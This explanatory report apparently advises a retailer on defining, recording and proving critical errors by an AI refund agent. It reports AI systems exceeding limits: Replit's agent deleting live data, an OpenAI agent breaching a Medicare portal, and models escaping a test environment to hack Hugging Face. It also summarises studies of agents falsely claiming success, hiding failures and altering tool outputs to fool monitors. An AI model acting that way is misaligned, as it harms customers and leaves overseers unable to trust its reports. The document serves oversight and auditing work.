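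The same task also produced a near miss when the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to the Medicare portal. In September Marles had described the agents' contact with the institute's website and two others as "entirely normal", since they had obtained only public information. That fairly describes the result, but the failed attempt was the first sign that the agent would keep going after a refusal.

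### Air Canada's chatbot

The oldest case involves a chatbot that was not a full AI agent, because it could only answer questions. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* recounts how a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount up to 90 days after flying. The airline's policy required approval before travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that said so.

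The customer found the error when Air Canada refused to pay. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in his favour in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Lessons from 5 Enterprise AI Failures* (Blake, 2026) goes too far in saying that the ruling established companies' liability for whatever their AI produces, since the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

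This case falls below the $5,000 threshold of a harm definition, but it counts as a critical error under a boundary definition because the chatbot promised something the policy did not allow. It would also count under the retailer's fourth entry, since the promise was worth more than $200. The link to the correct policy should make no difference, because a customer who has just received a clear answer has little reason to check it against another page.

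The argument for the harm definition is strongest in this case. The airline could repair the damage with a modest payment, and a company may reasonably decide that a single mistake of this size shouldn't stop an agent's promotion. The argument weakens if the chatbot gave other customers the same answer. Some of them would have given up when Air Canada refused them, and the airline would never have learned of their loss.

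### How the definitions classify the five cases

| Case | Who found it, and when | Harm definition | Boundary definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent found by IBM | IBM; date and method not reported | **Unclear**: depends on the total paid | **Counts** from the first improper refund |
| Drinks maker | Not reported; after hundreds of thousands of surplus cans | **Counts**, almost certainly | **Does not count** unless the company had limited total production |
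| Replit's coding agent | The user, while working with the agent | **Does not count**: he restored the data | **Counts**: it deleted live data during a freeze |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, within 54 days; the agency learned after 83 | **Does not count** on present evidence | **Counts** if the list covers other organisations' access controls |
| Air Canada's chatbot | The customer, when the airline refused his claim | **Does not count**: about C$812 | **Counts**: it promised what the policy did not allow |

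The boundary definition counts four of the five cases, and the harm definition clearly counts only one. These counts don't give a general rate, because someone chose to publicise these cases, and a system that breaks a rule makes a better story than one that slowly wastes money within its authority. The drinks maker's case is the reason to keep at least one entry based on harm.

### The European Union's "serious incident"

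An organisation might hope to avoid all this drafting by borrowing a definition from the law. The EU's AI Act has one in Article 3(49). In the amended text that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
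- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- somebody infringes obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Most of this definition requires serious harm. The item on fundamental rights is closer to a boundary, because an infringement counts even without a demonstrable injury. If the refund agent gave a European customer's address to a stranger, the disclosure might qualify, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right.

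The duty to report in Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops or commissions a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so a retailer that built its refund agent would be a provider, and one that bought the agent would normally be a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents they identify. The high-risk category covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as the safety components of certain products. It doesn't ordinarily cover refunds, so the retailer would have no duty under Article 73 in either role.

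The retailer might still have to report the disclosure of the address under the EU's data-protection regulation, which the AI Act leaves intact. That regulation requires a company to notify the authority of a personal-data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments which took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and assess these systems.

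Article 73 sits outside the chapter that contains the postponed requirements. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act's remaining provisions generally apply, so a lawyer could argue that Article 73 has formally applied since then. But the postponement appears to include the rules that make a system high-risk, so the article probably binds no one today.

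Since August 2025, a separate duty under the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had signed the code, but an incident in which agents filled a German wiki did not fit cleanly into either category.

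### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies work at that scale, and a retailer that runs its agent on one of their models is not a frontier developer.

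The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

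A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, resembles a boundary definition since it requires no injury. It is narrow, however, because the deception must also indicate a catastrophic risk.

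| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
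| Position at the end of 2026 | Little or no practical effect before 2 December 2027 | In force |

### Why the five cases fall below both thresholds

Probably none of the five failures would require a report under either law. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, and the known losses are far below $1 billion. Three of the systems belonged to ordinary businesses, to which SB 53 does not apply. Even if the EU reporting duty were fully in effect and all five failures had happened in Europe, it would not apply, because issuing refunds, ordering drinks, writing code and answering airline customers are not high-risk uses.

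Dropping the high-risk condition and applying only the wording of Article 3(49) changes the results little. The drinks maker's wasted stock might qualify as a serious incident if a court regarded it as serious harm to property. The restored database and the C$812 payment would not qualify. The improper refunds might if they had gone on long enough, but the published facts are not enough to tell.

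The Medicare case comes closest, since OpenAI is a frontier developer and its agent got past a government's security. But SB 53's deception clause covers models that deceive their own developer, and the published accounts describe an agent that got around another organisation's controls. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so it arguably covers an agent that was using live websites. Anyone making that argument would still have to show one of the four serious outcomes, and aggregate statistics and file names are weak evidence for that.

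OpenAI has proposed closing part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal comes close to describing the Medicare breach, and it would cover such conduct whether or not anyone had suffered a loss.

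Legal deadlines would also have helped only in part, because both laws count from the day the company learns of the incident. A 15-day limit on reporting the Medicare breach would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the limit began to run.

An incident that no AI reporting rule covers can still have legal consequences. Air Canada lost under the ordinary law on careless misstatements. Australia is examining whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for it to members of parliament. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack in July, in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI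 company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the claims are for unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance. No court has ruled on them yet.

It makes sense for the legal thresholds to be high, because a regulator that received a report of every improper refund would soon stop reading them. But a retailer deciding whether to promote its agent needs to know about much smaller failures while it can still act on them. SB 53's $1 billion is 200,000 times the $5,000 limit in the retailer's fifth entry. An organisation that used either legal definition as its whole list would probably have recorded no critical errors in any of these five cases, and could have promoted every system.

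The retailer should therefore count any incident it must report by law as a critical error, and add the smaller outcomes that matter to its own decision. It should record an incident without waiting for its lawyers to decide whether it is reportable. In the Medicare case, OpenAI spent 29 days on validation and investigation after its security team had documented the breach, and an agent awaiting promotion could have handled another 1,160 refunds in that time.

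## Who may record a critical error

A list of critical errors affects an agent's promotion only if someone notices a breach and records it. If the manager who runs the refund agent also takes the reports, judges them and decides on the promotion, she can keep the record clean without lying, by giving the agent the benefit of the doubt each time. The retailer can make this much harder by dividing these four powers among different people.

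### Four powers and who should hold them

Anyone, including customers and warehouse staff, should be able to report a suspected critical error without proof. A recorder (a person or system entitled to make entries) then creates a provisional record of the suspected error. The recorder checks only whether the report, if true, would match an entry on the list. Someone else examines the evidence and confirms or dismisses the record. The person who decides on promotion accepts confirmed records without re-examining them.

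People who record a critical error should not have to prove it occurred, because they will report fewer errors if they expect to defend each report. Hospitals in England already handle Never Events in roughly this way. Staff report an incident, and NHS England later judges whether it meets the definition.

Errors should also be confirmed by someone other than the person who decides on the promotion. A head of customer service who wants the savings from a promotion, and can get them by dismissing one reported error, will find it easy to decide that an ambiguous case was not a critical error. At the retailer, the finance manager could rule on payments and the data-protection officer on disclosures, while the head of customer service decides on the promotion.

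The agent's owner should be free to report and record critical errors, and to answer other people's reports, but she shouldn't rule on any report. Bara requires a named person to be accountable for every AI output, arguing that nobody has enough incentive to keep up the checks if accountability rests with a process. That is a good reason to have an owner, but being accountable also gives her a reason to explain errors away.

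Small teams can't assign every role to a different person. In Bara's framework, people working alone or in pairs review their own output against a checklist, teams of three to seven rotate peer review, and larger departments appoint a validation lead. A two-person business could still ask its accountant to decide whether a suspected critical error is one. Such cases are rare, so this would take little of the accountant's time.

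### What each possible recorder can see

| Recorder | What they can see | What they tend to miss | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The conversation, order and payment for each refund in the sample | The other 80% of refunds, and losses spread over many of them | Often works beside the team that wants the promotion |
| Any employee | Side effects, such as a payment that matches no return | Anything outside their own job | May dislike the agent, or fear blame for speaking up |
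| Affected customer | Their own outcome, such as a missing refund | Errors in their favour, and disclosures nobody told them about | May want money or an apology |
| Automated monitor | Every action in the log | Errors its designers didn't foresee | None of its own, but the people who set its thresholds may have one |
| Independent audit function | Any record it asks for, across teams | Recent events, because it samples and arrives late | Little stake in this promotion |
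| Vendor | Faults that recur across its customers | The retailer's own policies and circumstances | Wants to keep and expand the contract |
| The agent itself | Every step in its own working context | Failures that nothing in its input reveals | No career to protect, but its training may have rewarded looking successful |

Customers are useful recorders because they notice errors that don't show up in the company's own figures. In *The Trust Stack*, Lee describes three public failures, including Air Canada's, and says the customer found each problem before the company did. Lee works for Delight.ai, which sells tools for overseeing agents, and three well-known cases can't show how often customers find errors first. One of the cases also shows that customers may be unhappy without knowing that the agent made an error. In April 2025 the support agent of Cursor, a maker of coding software, blamed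 a login bug on a one-device policy that did not exist, and some users cancelled over the supposed policy.

Customers are least likely to report an error that benefits them. In Lee's example, an agent approves a refund on a $2,100 order without authority. The conversation closes in under a minute and nobody escalates it. The customer has no reason to complain, so the retailer needs a monitor that compares every payment with the agent's limits, or a finance clerk who does the same by hand.

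A monitor can check a payment limit exactly but is much less reliable on anything that needs judgement, and AI models used as monitors make their own errors. An auditor can test the people and the software together. Bara suggests having outside reviewers assess whether a team's checks work, and planting known errors to see how many of them reviewers catch. He concedes that a team under pressure may drop these practices first.

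A vendor may find errors that everyone else has missed, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. The retailer should require its vendor by contract to report suspected errors, but shouldn't let the vendor dismiss them. Vendors may also sell products that combine several of the four powers. Lee describes a system that looks for failures, proposes a fix, tests it, scores the new version against the old one and deploys it if it meets the rules. This may well be a good way to improve an agent, but the product is scoring its own changes, so the retailer should not accept those scores as its evidence for promotion.

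### Letting anyone trigger a demotion, or counting only corrections

Bara and IDC both require zero critical errors, but they differ on who can record one. Bara lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval, while IDC counts only the grave errors that a person corrected.

IDC's rule is practical because each correction leaves a dated record in the software without anyone having to file a report, and a person has already looked at the case. But a grave error can easily go uncorrected. If the agent discloses one home address during the 90 days, there is an 80% chance that the conversation falls outside the reviewer's random sample. Even if she sees it, she may have nothing to correct, because she can't take the address back. On a literal reading of IDC's condition, the agent would keep its clean record in both cases.

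Unreviewed cases can also inflate an agent's agreement rate. IDC suggests that an agent present its own case for more autonomy, and gives a sample message reporting 1,240 invoice exceptions, of which the team modified 15, "a 98.8% concurrence rate". That figure is fair if the team reviewed all 1,240. But suppose the retailer's reviewer sees 720 refunds and corrects 9, so she agrees with 98.75% of them. Dividing the same 9 corrections by all 3,600 refunds gives 99.75%, which treats the 2,880 refunds that nobody checked as though she had approved them. IDC sensibly also wants the agent to say which situations its record doesn't cover. The retailer should add the number of cases a person reviewed, taken from the review software instead of from the agent.

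Bara's rule catches more errors, because a colleague can act on one that the reviewer never saw. It also produces more false alarms. If a mistaken report puts the refund agent back under full review, a clerk checks 40 refunds a day instead of 8. At three minutes each, the extra 32 take a little over an hour and a half. That is a reasonable amount of work to stop an agent that might be giving out addresses, but it would become a burden if someone who disliked the agent reported it every week. The rule also makes it harder for an employee to report a mere doubt, knowing that the report will restrict a colleague's agent.

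The retailer can combine the two. Any employee report that matches the list, or any correction of a grave outcome, creates a provisional record and a temporary restriction. Only the finance manager or data-protection officer can then confirm the error or lift the restriction. Customer complaints go to a service clerk, who must record any that match the list, whether or not she believes them.

### How truthfully agents report their own failures

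An agent is a convenient recorder because it is present at every refund and asking it takes little effort. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared what agents reported with what they had done.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files in five tasks and explain how they had scoped each review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete runs, agents admitted the gap in only 19.6%, didn't mention it in 27.5% and claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the faults planted in the files, against 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers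 made the tasks demanding on purpose and caution against applying the rates to all agent work. A single refund involves far less reading, so a refund agent would have fewer chances to skip something.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers a case closer to the retailer's. It analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, some about refunds, and used a program to check whether the database had reached the correct final state. Agents that failed often claimed success in their last message, for example by announcing a refund that did not exist. This happened in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, and the rate ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model. Most conversations succeeded, so these false claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations.

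In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was only 3% of failures. Advani warns that one set of tasks with 15 false claims can't establish the cause. Still, the retailer could cheaply have its payment system, rather than the agent, send each customer a receipt showing the amount, the account and how to report a mistake.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) concludes that agents report a failed tool honestly when they are told about it, and that they invent values mostly when their input contains no notice of the failure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much worse behaviour when they gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or missing files. When agents could not open the file they needed, the best model failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and the worst in 97.5%. Some agents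 wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the one they were supposed to download.

The required answer format may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues found more concealment when a task demanded a strict output format. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a similar pattern in 3,600 responses from six models, each written after a visible tool failure. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. Among the first three models they tested, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers and close to zero with a neutral prompt. A refund agent that must close every case as "paid" or "refused" may therefore report one of them when neither is true.

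Zhu and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling the models to be transparent cut false claims of success to 9.3%. Requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut such claims to 0.8%. The required fields look like the better choice for the retailer, but every task in the experiment involved a failure, so the experiment didn't measure how often such a form would make an agent report problems that don't exist. A form also can't help with an error the agent doesn't know about, such as mistaking an impersonator for the real customer.

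Developers have tried to train models to be more candid, as in OpenAI's work on "confessions". In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model on 770 short examples of answering whether its previous answer was true. When asked, the model then also admitted to secret objectives the researchers had given it, but it pursued them as often as before. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model for honestly admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still concealed what they had not reviewed or claimed a full review in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

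Candour can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times in the same way, rewarding only correct solutions. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny differences in how the computers rounded numbers alone moved that share from 19% to 85%. The share also varied among larger models, although their puzzle-solving varied more too. A retailer that has tested its agent's honesty should therefore test it again after every model update, even if the agent seems to work as before.

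Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% of those and after the developer objected in 91.49%. Like IDC's rule, the study can't include an error that nobody objected to. It also leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, so it probably understates how often agents correct themselves.

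### How much weight a self-report deserves

If the agent admits a possible critical error, the retailer should enter a provisional record at once. An admission is easy to check and points the reviewer to a particular refund. False admissions also seem uncommon, at least in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where 0–1% of models without a secret objective claimed to have one. But an admission alone shouldn't confirm the error, because an agent can be wrong about its own actions. For example, Replit's agent told its user that he couldn't restore his data, but he later did.

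A report of no errors deserves very little weight. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent made a critical error during the period, and that the agent would admit one about 20% of the time, close to the rate that Smyth and colleagues found for incomplete reviews. If the agent reports nothing, the chance that it made an error is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 0.082.

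The retailer's estimate has fallen from 10% to 8.2% because the agent reported no error. How often the agent actually admits refund errors is unknown, but the rate would have to be very high, and stay high after every update, before the lack of a report could replace other checks.

Relying on self-reports would also penalise honest agents. If two agents make the same errors and one admits 90% of them while the other admits 26%, the more honest agent will have the worse record and the retailer may promote the other one. The retailer can avoid this by using admissions to find errors but never comparing agents by how many they admit.

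### How to settle a dispute

The agent's owner knows the system well and will sometimes be right to dispute a provisional record. The retailer might, for example, give her two working days to object in writing, and require the finance manager or data-protection officer to decide within five working days of the entry. Short limits are fairer to the owner because her agent stays restricted while she waits. If the deadline passes without a decision, the record should continue to block promotion, because otherwise an agent could be promoted just because the decision was delayed.

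Either side could appeal once, to an internal auditor or an outside accountant, if they had new evidence or could show that whoever made the first decision misread the list. An unlimited right to appeal would favour the owner, who usually cares more about the outcome than the clerk who filed the report does.

The owner should not be able to delete a record, even a mistaken one. A dismissed record should stay in the system with the reason and the name of the person who dismissed it. If the owner could delete records, nobody could later tell whether 90 days with no critical error on record had actually passed without one. Four dismissals under the same entry also suggest that its wording is unclear or that someone is too lenient, and an auditor can only investigate if the records still exist. Where privacy law requires the retailer to erase a customer's details, it can blank them out and keep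 the rest of the record.

### A dispute over one refund

On day 52 a customer writes that she wants to return a $140 coat and a $95 pair of boots from the same order. The agent opens two cases and pays both refunds, $235 in total, within a minute and without a clerk's approval. The customer is satisfied, and the conversation is not in the reviewer's random sample.

Later that day, a finance clerk notices two refunds on one order, made a minute apart. She enters a provisional record under the third entry on the retailer's list, which forbids the agent from paying more than $200 on one return request without approval, whether in one payment or several. From then on, a clerk approves every refund before the agent pays it.

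The owner objects the next day. She points out that the customer was entitled to the full $235, so the retailer lost nothing. She also argues that there were two requests, since the list allows the agent to refund two items that a customer returns a week apart. She attaches the agent's summary, which describes "two separate requests, each within the limit".

The finance manager reads the customer's original message and finds that she asked for both refunds in one sentence. The second case existed only because the agent opened it. The summary accurately describes how the agent handled the return, but the customer still made only one request. The breach counts even though it caused no loss, because the entry covers any breach of the limit. On day 55 he confirms the critical error, so the head of customer service can't promote the agent at the end of this period.

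The three days of full review required 96 extra checks by the retailer, which took just under five hours of a clerk's time. If the customer had asked about the boots only after receiving the money for the coat, the finance manager should have dismissed the record and returned the agent to its previous level of review. The owner might still reasonably complain that the list never defined "one request". The approvers can add a definition before the next qualifying period, but it would not change the ruling on this refund.

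## The evidence needed to record a critical error

The finance manager settled the dispute over the $235 refund by reading the customer's message, which contained one request, not the two described in the agent's summary. He could do this only because the retailer had kept the message. Before the qualifying period starts, the retailer therefore needs to decide what evidence a record requires, so that it can set up its systems to collect it.

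### What a record must establish

| Fact to establish | Best evidence | How weaker evidence misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary in force at the time | The signed, dated list, and the limits set in the payment system that day | Today's policy page may be newer than the refund |
| The action the agent took | The tool-call log, with the tool, the exact inputs, the result and the time | A log of requests alone includes payments that failed |
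| The resulting state | A snapshot of the order before the action, and the payment processor's record after it | The customer may have changed her card since |
| The agent's version | The deployment log, covering the model, its instructions and its tools | The retailer may already have replaced the faulty version |
| The link between the action and the outcome | A reference number shared by the case, the tool call and the payment, plus the customer's message | A clerk or another system may have made the payment |

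*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep full activity logs, the agent's exact version, a log of changes between versions, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

The result of an action is as important to record as the request. *Soei* examined 45 real sessions with coding agents, in which 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. If the refund agent's payments failed at the same rate, a log of only requests would include about 40 refunds in 90 days that customers never received.

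It is easy to forget to save a snapshot of the earlier state because nobody needs it until something goes wrong. AWS includes one in the audit record for every action, along with the policy rule that applied, so that operators can recover from mistakes. The retailer could also use such a snapshot to prove which card was on an order when the agent paid.

### Collecting evidence while the agent works

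Some evidence can't be reconstructed later. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that a system should produce proof at the moment of each decision. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. With logs like these, the retailer couldn't check its second entry, which allows a refund to a different account if a clerk approves it first.

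An approval also has to match the action the agent took. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider deposits money and pays users when the agent breaks a stated promise. The scheme's verifier accepts an approval only if it came before the action and names that action's session, tool and inputs. If a clerk approves a payment of $120 to one card and the agent then pays $120 to another, the verifier rejects the approval.

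The people who run an agent may be tempted to alter its log. In one test, Hua and colleagues deleted a forbidden action from the provider's records before the provider finalized them, and the verifier found no violation. When they repeated the test with a user who held a signed receipt for each logged step, the log didn't match the receipts, and the verifier ruled against the provider.

A retailer can get much of this protection by immediately copying each entry to storage that neither the agent nor its owner can edit. It can also give each entry a digital fingerprint computed partly from the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. Neither step takes much time or storage. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and *Soei*'s chained record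 was a fifth the size of the raw logs. However, these methods can't reveal actions that the system never logged.

The retailer must also keep the evidence for the whole qualifying period, and should keep it some months longer for late complaints. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A retailer that relied on a vendor with such a policy would have lost the log of a day-40 disclosure before day 90, so it should keep its own copy. It should remove passwords and access keys before it stores anything, because long storage gives them more time to leak. *Soei* found text resembling such secrets in the raw logs of 16 of its 45 sessions.

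### Why the agent's explanation is weak proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can point an investigator to the cause of an error, such as a false assumption about which card the customer meant. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. An agent can give a sensible reason for a payment it made for another reason, or for none that anyone can identify.

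*Soei* treats everything an agent reports as a claim that needs separate proof. Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing files, 186 (58%) had no test or other check between the edit and the claim. Much of the unchecked work may have been fine, but "complete" in these logs often meant only that the agent had stopped working on the item. All the sessions came from one developer's computer.

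Even a tool's logged reply is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. In an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, cited by Hua and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Those agents were breaking into another company's systems, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a refund agent would do the same. Still, the finding is a good reason to take proof of payment from the payment processor.

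The record can include the agent's explanation, labelled as a claim. None of the five facts should depend on it.

### Whether an error occurred and who is to blame

Bad outcomes usually have several causes. Ezell and colleagues sort these causes into system factors, such as training and instructions; contextual factors, such as bad data, faulty tools and malicious messages; and cognitive errors, their term for observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. For example, all three could contribute to an agent sending a payment to a stranger.

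The finance manager should decide whether a critical error occurred before anyone discusses blame. To do this, he compares the outcome with the signed list, including its exclusions. Assigning blame means deciding who has to repair what, which can take weeks. If he combined the two decisions, the agent's owner could avoid a record by showing that somebody else had also made a mistake.

Hua and colleagues describe two cases that suggest an agent's violation can be identified before its cause is known. In one, an attacker hid a transfer order in a Morse-code message and had the Grok chatbot decode it, which led a bot with access to a crypto wallet to send tokens worth about $150,000. In the other, a stranger asked an agent for about $320 in cryptocurrency and the agent sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The first was an attack and the second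 was reported as a mistake. Under a cap on payments, both transfers would have counted as violations without anyone establishing why they happened.

The table applies the retailer's list to five common causes.

| Contributing cause | Example | Critical error? | Who makes the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | The owner's prompt tells the agent to pay whatever account the customer names | **Yes**: the payment breaks the signed boundary, and the prompt is part of the agent | The owner |
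| Faulty data | The order record already held a stranger's account | **No**: the second entry excludes it | Whoever maintains the order records |
| Broken tool | The payment tool reports a failure after paying $120, and the agent pays again | **Yes**: it paid $240 on one request, and the third entry has no exclusion for faulty tools | The payments team; the owner adds a check before retries |
| Outside attacker | Hidden text in an email tells the agent to use a new account | **Yes**: the agent will meet such emails after promotion too | The owner and the security team |
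| Human approval | A clerk approves a different account | **No**, if the clerk saw the true account and amount; **yes**, if the agent misstated or later changed them | The manager who designed the approval screen, if it hid the details |

The ruling on the broken tool is harsh, since the agent acted on false information. For the next period, the approvers might reasonably exclude cases where the agent could not check whether the first payment had gone through.

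Asking for a single main cause can also mislead. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action may combine several decisions, each based on different earlier information. For example, an agent issuing a refund may have taken the amount correctly from the returns policy but the destination from a forged email. An investigator will learn more by asking where the destination came from than by asking what caused the refund.

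### How accurately AI graders and people find violations

The retailer will probably want an AI model to grade the 3,600 conversations, because nobody there will read them all. A grader can miss real violations or flag clean cases, and an overall agreement rate can hide both faults. If refunds in four of the 3,600 conversations were critical errors, a grader that approved every conversation would be right 99.9% of the time and miss all four.

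Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge. It compared an AI grader with an automatic check of 1,917 agent logs, each deciding whether the evidence in the log supported the agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of cases. But the automatic check accepted 20.9% of answers and the grader only 6.4%, and two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree on

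0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%.

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved: (77.6 − 75.4) / (100 − 75.4) = 0.09.

The highest false-alarm rate comes from a simulated flight-booking agent. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with two people on four rules that required some judgement. The grader flagged 77% of cases and the people flagged 20%. One rule, which the researchers rated critical, required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Every alarm the grader raised under that rule was false. The grader had given the same answer on more than 90% of repeated tests, so its consistency did not show that it was accurate.

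A grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of violation. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with long-term memory. Its grader found nearly every breach of confidentiality but raised many false alarms, partly because it hallucinated leaks or confused one person with another. For breaches of authorisation, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed more violations.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic quality gate stopped none of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader noted a suspected bug in 125. But it had no category for errors in the cart or in confirming an order, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about them under "brand voice". The gate also didn't use the grader's scores.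 The retailer can avoid this by making each entry on its list a category for the grader and sending every alarm to a person.

Hua and colleagues tested programs that apply exact rules to detect violations in simulated airline and retail customer service. With ordinary logs, the programs missed most of the runs that contained violations. Detection more than tripled when the researchers added a step that logged the customer's approval of each exact action.

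| Study and grader | Violations missed | Clean cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: AI, four booking rules | 4 of 42 (10%) | 121 of 165 (73%) | 24% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*: AI, confidentiality | 1 of 62 (2%) | 95 of 793 (12%) | 39% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*: AI, authorisation | 9 of 64 (14%) | 26 of 791 (3%) | 68% |
| Hua and colleagues: exact rules, ordinary logs | 225 of 274 (82%) | 1 of 53 (2%) | 98% |
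| Hua and colleagues: exact rules, approvals logged | 110 of 274 (40%) | 1 of 53 (2%) | 99% |

These rates come from different tasks and were measured against different kinds of reference labels, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Hua and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three AI models, which matched human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled customer-service runs.

Long cases are hard for AI graders. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI graders with three human annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The graders agreed strongly with the annotators on questions such as whether an agent had read a file, but struggled when they had to follow every action through a long log. Zhang and colleagues also found that their grader did worst on defects spread over several turns. A refund split into two payments is one such defect.

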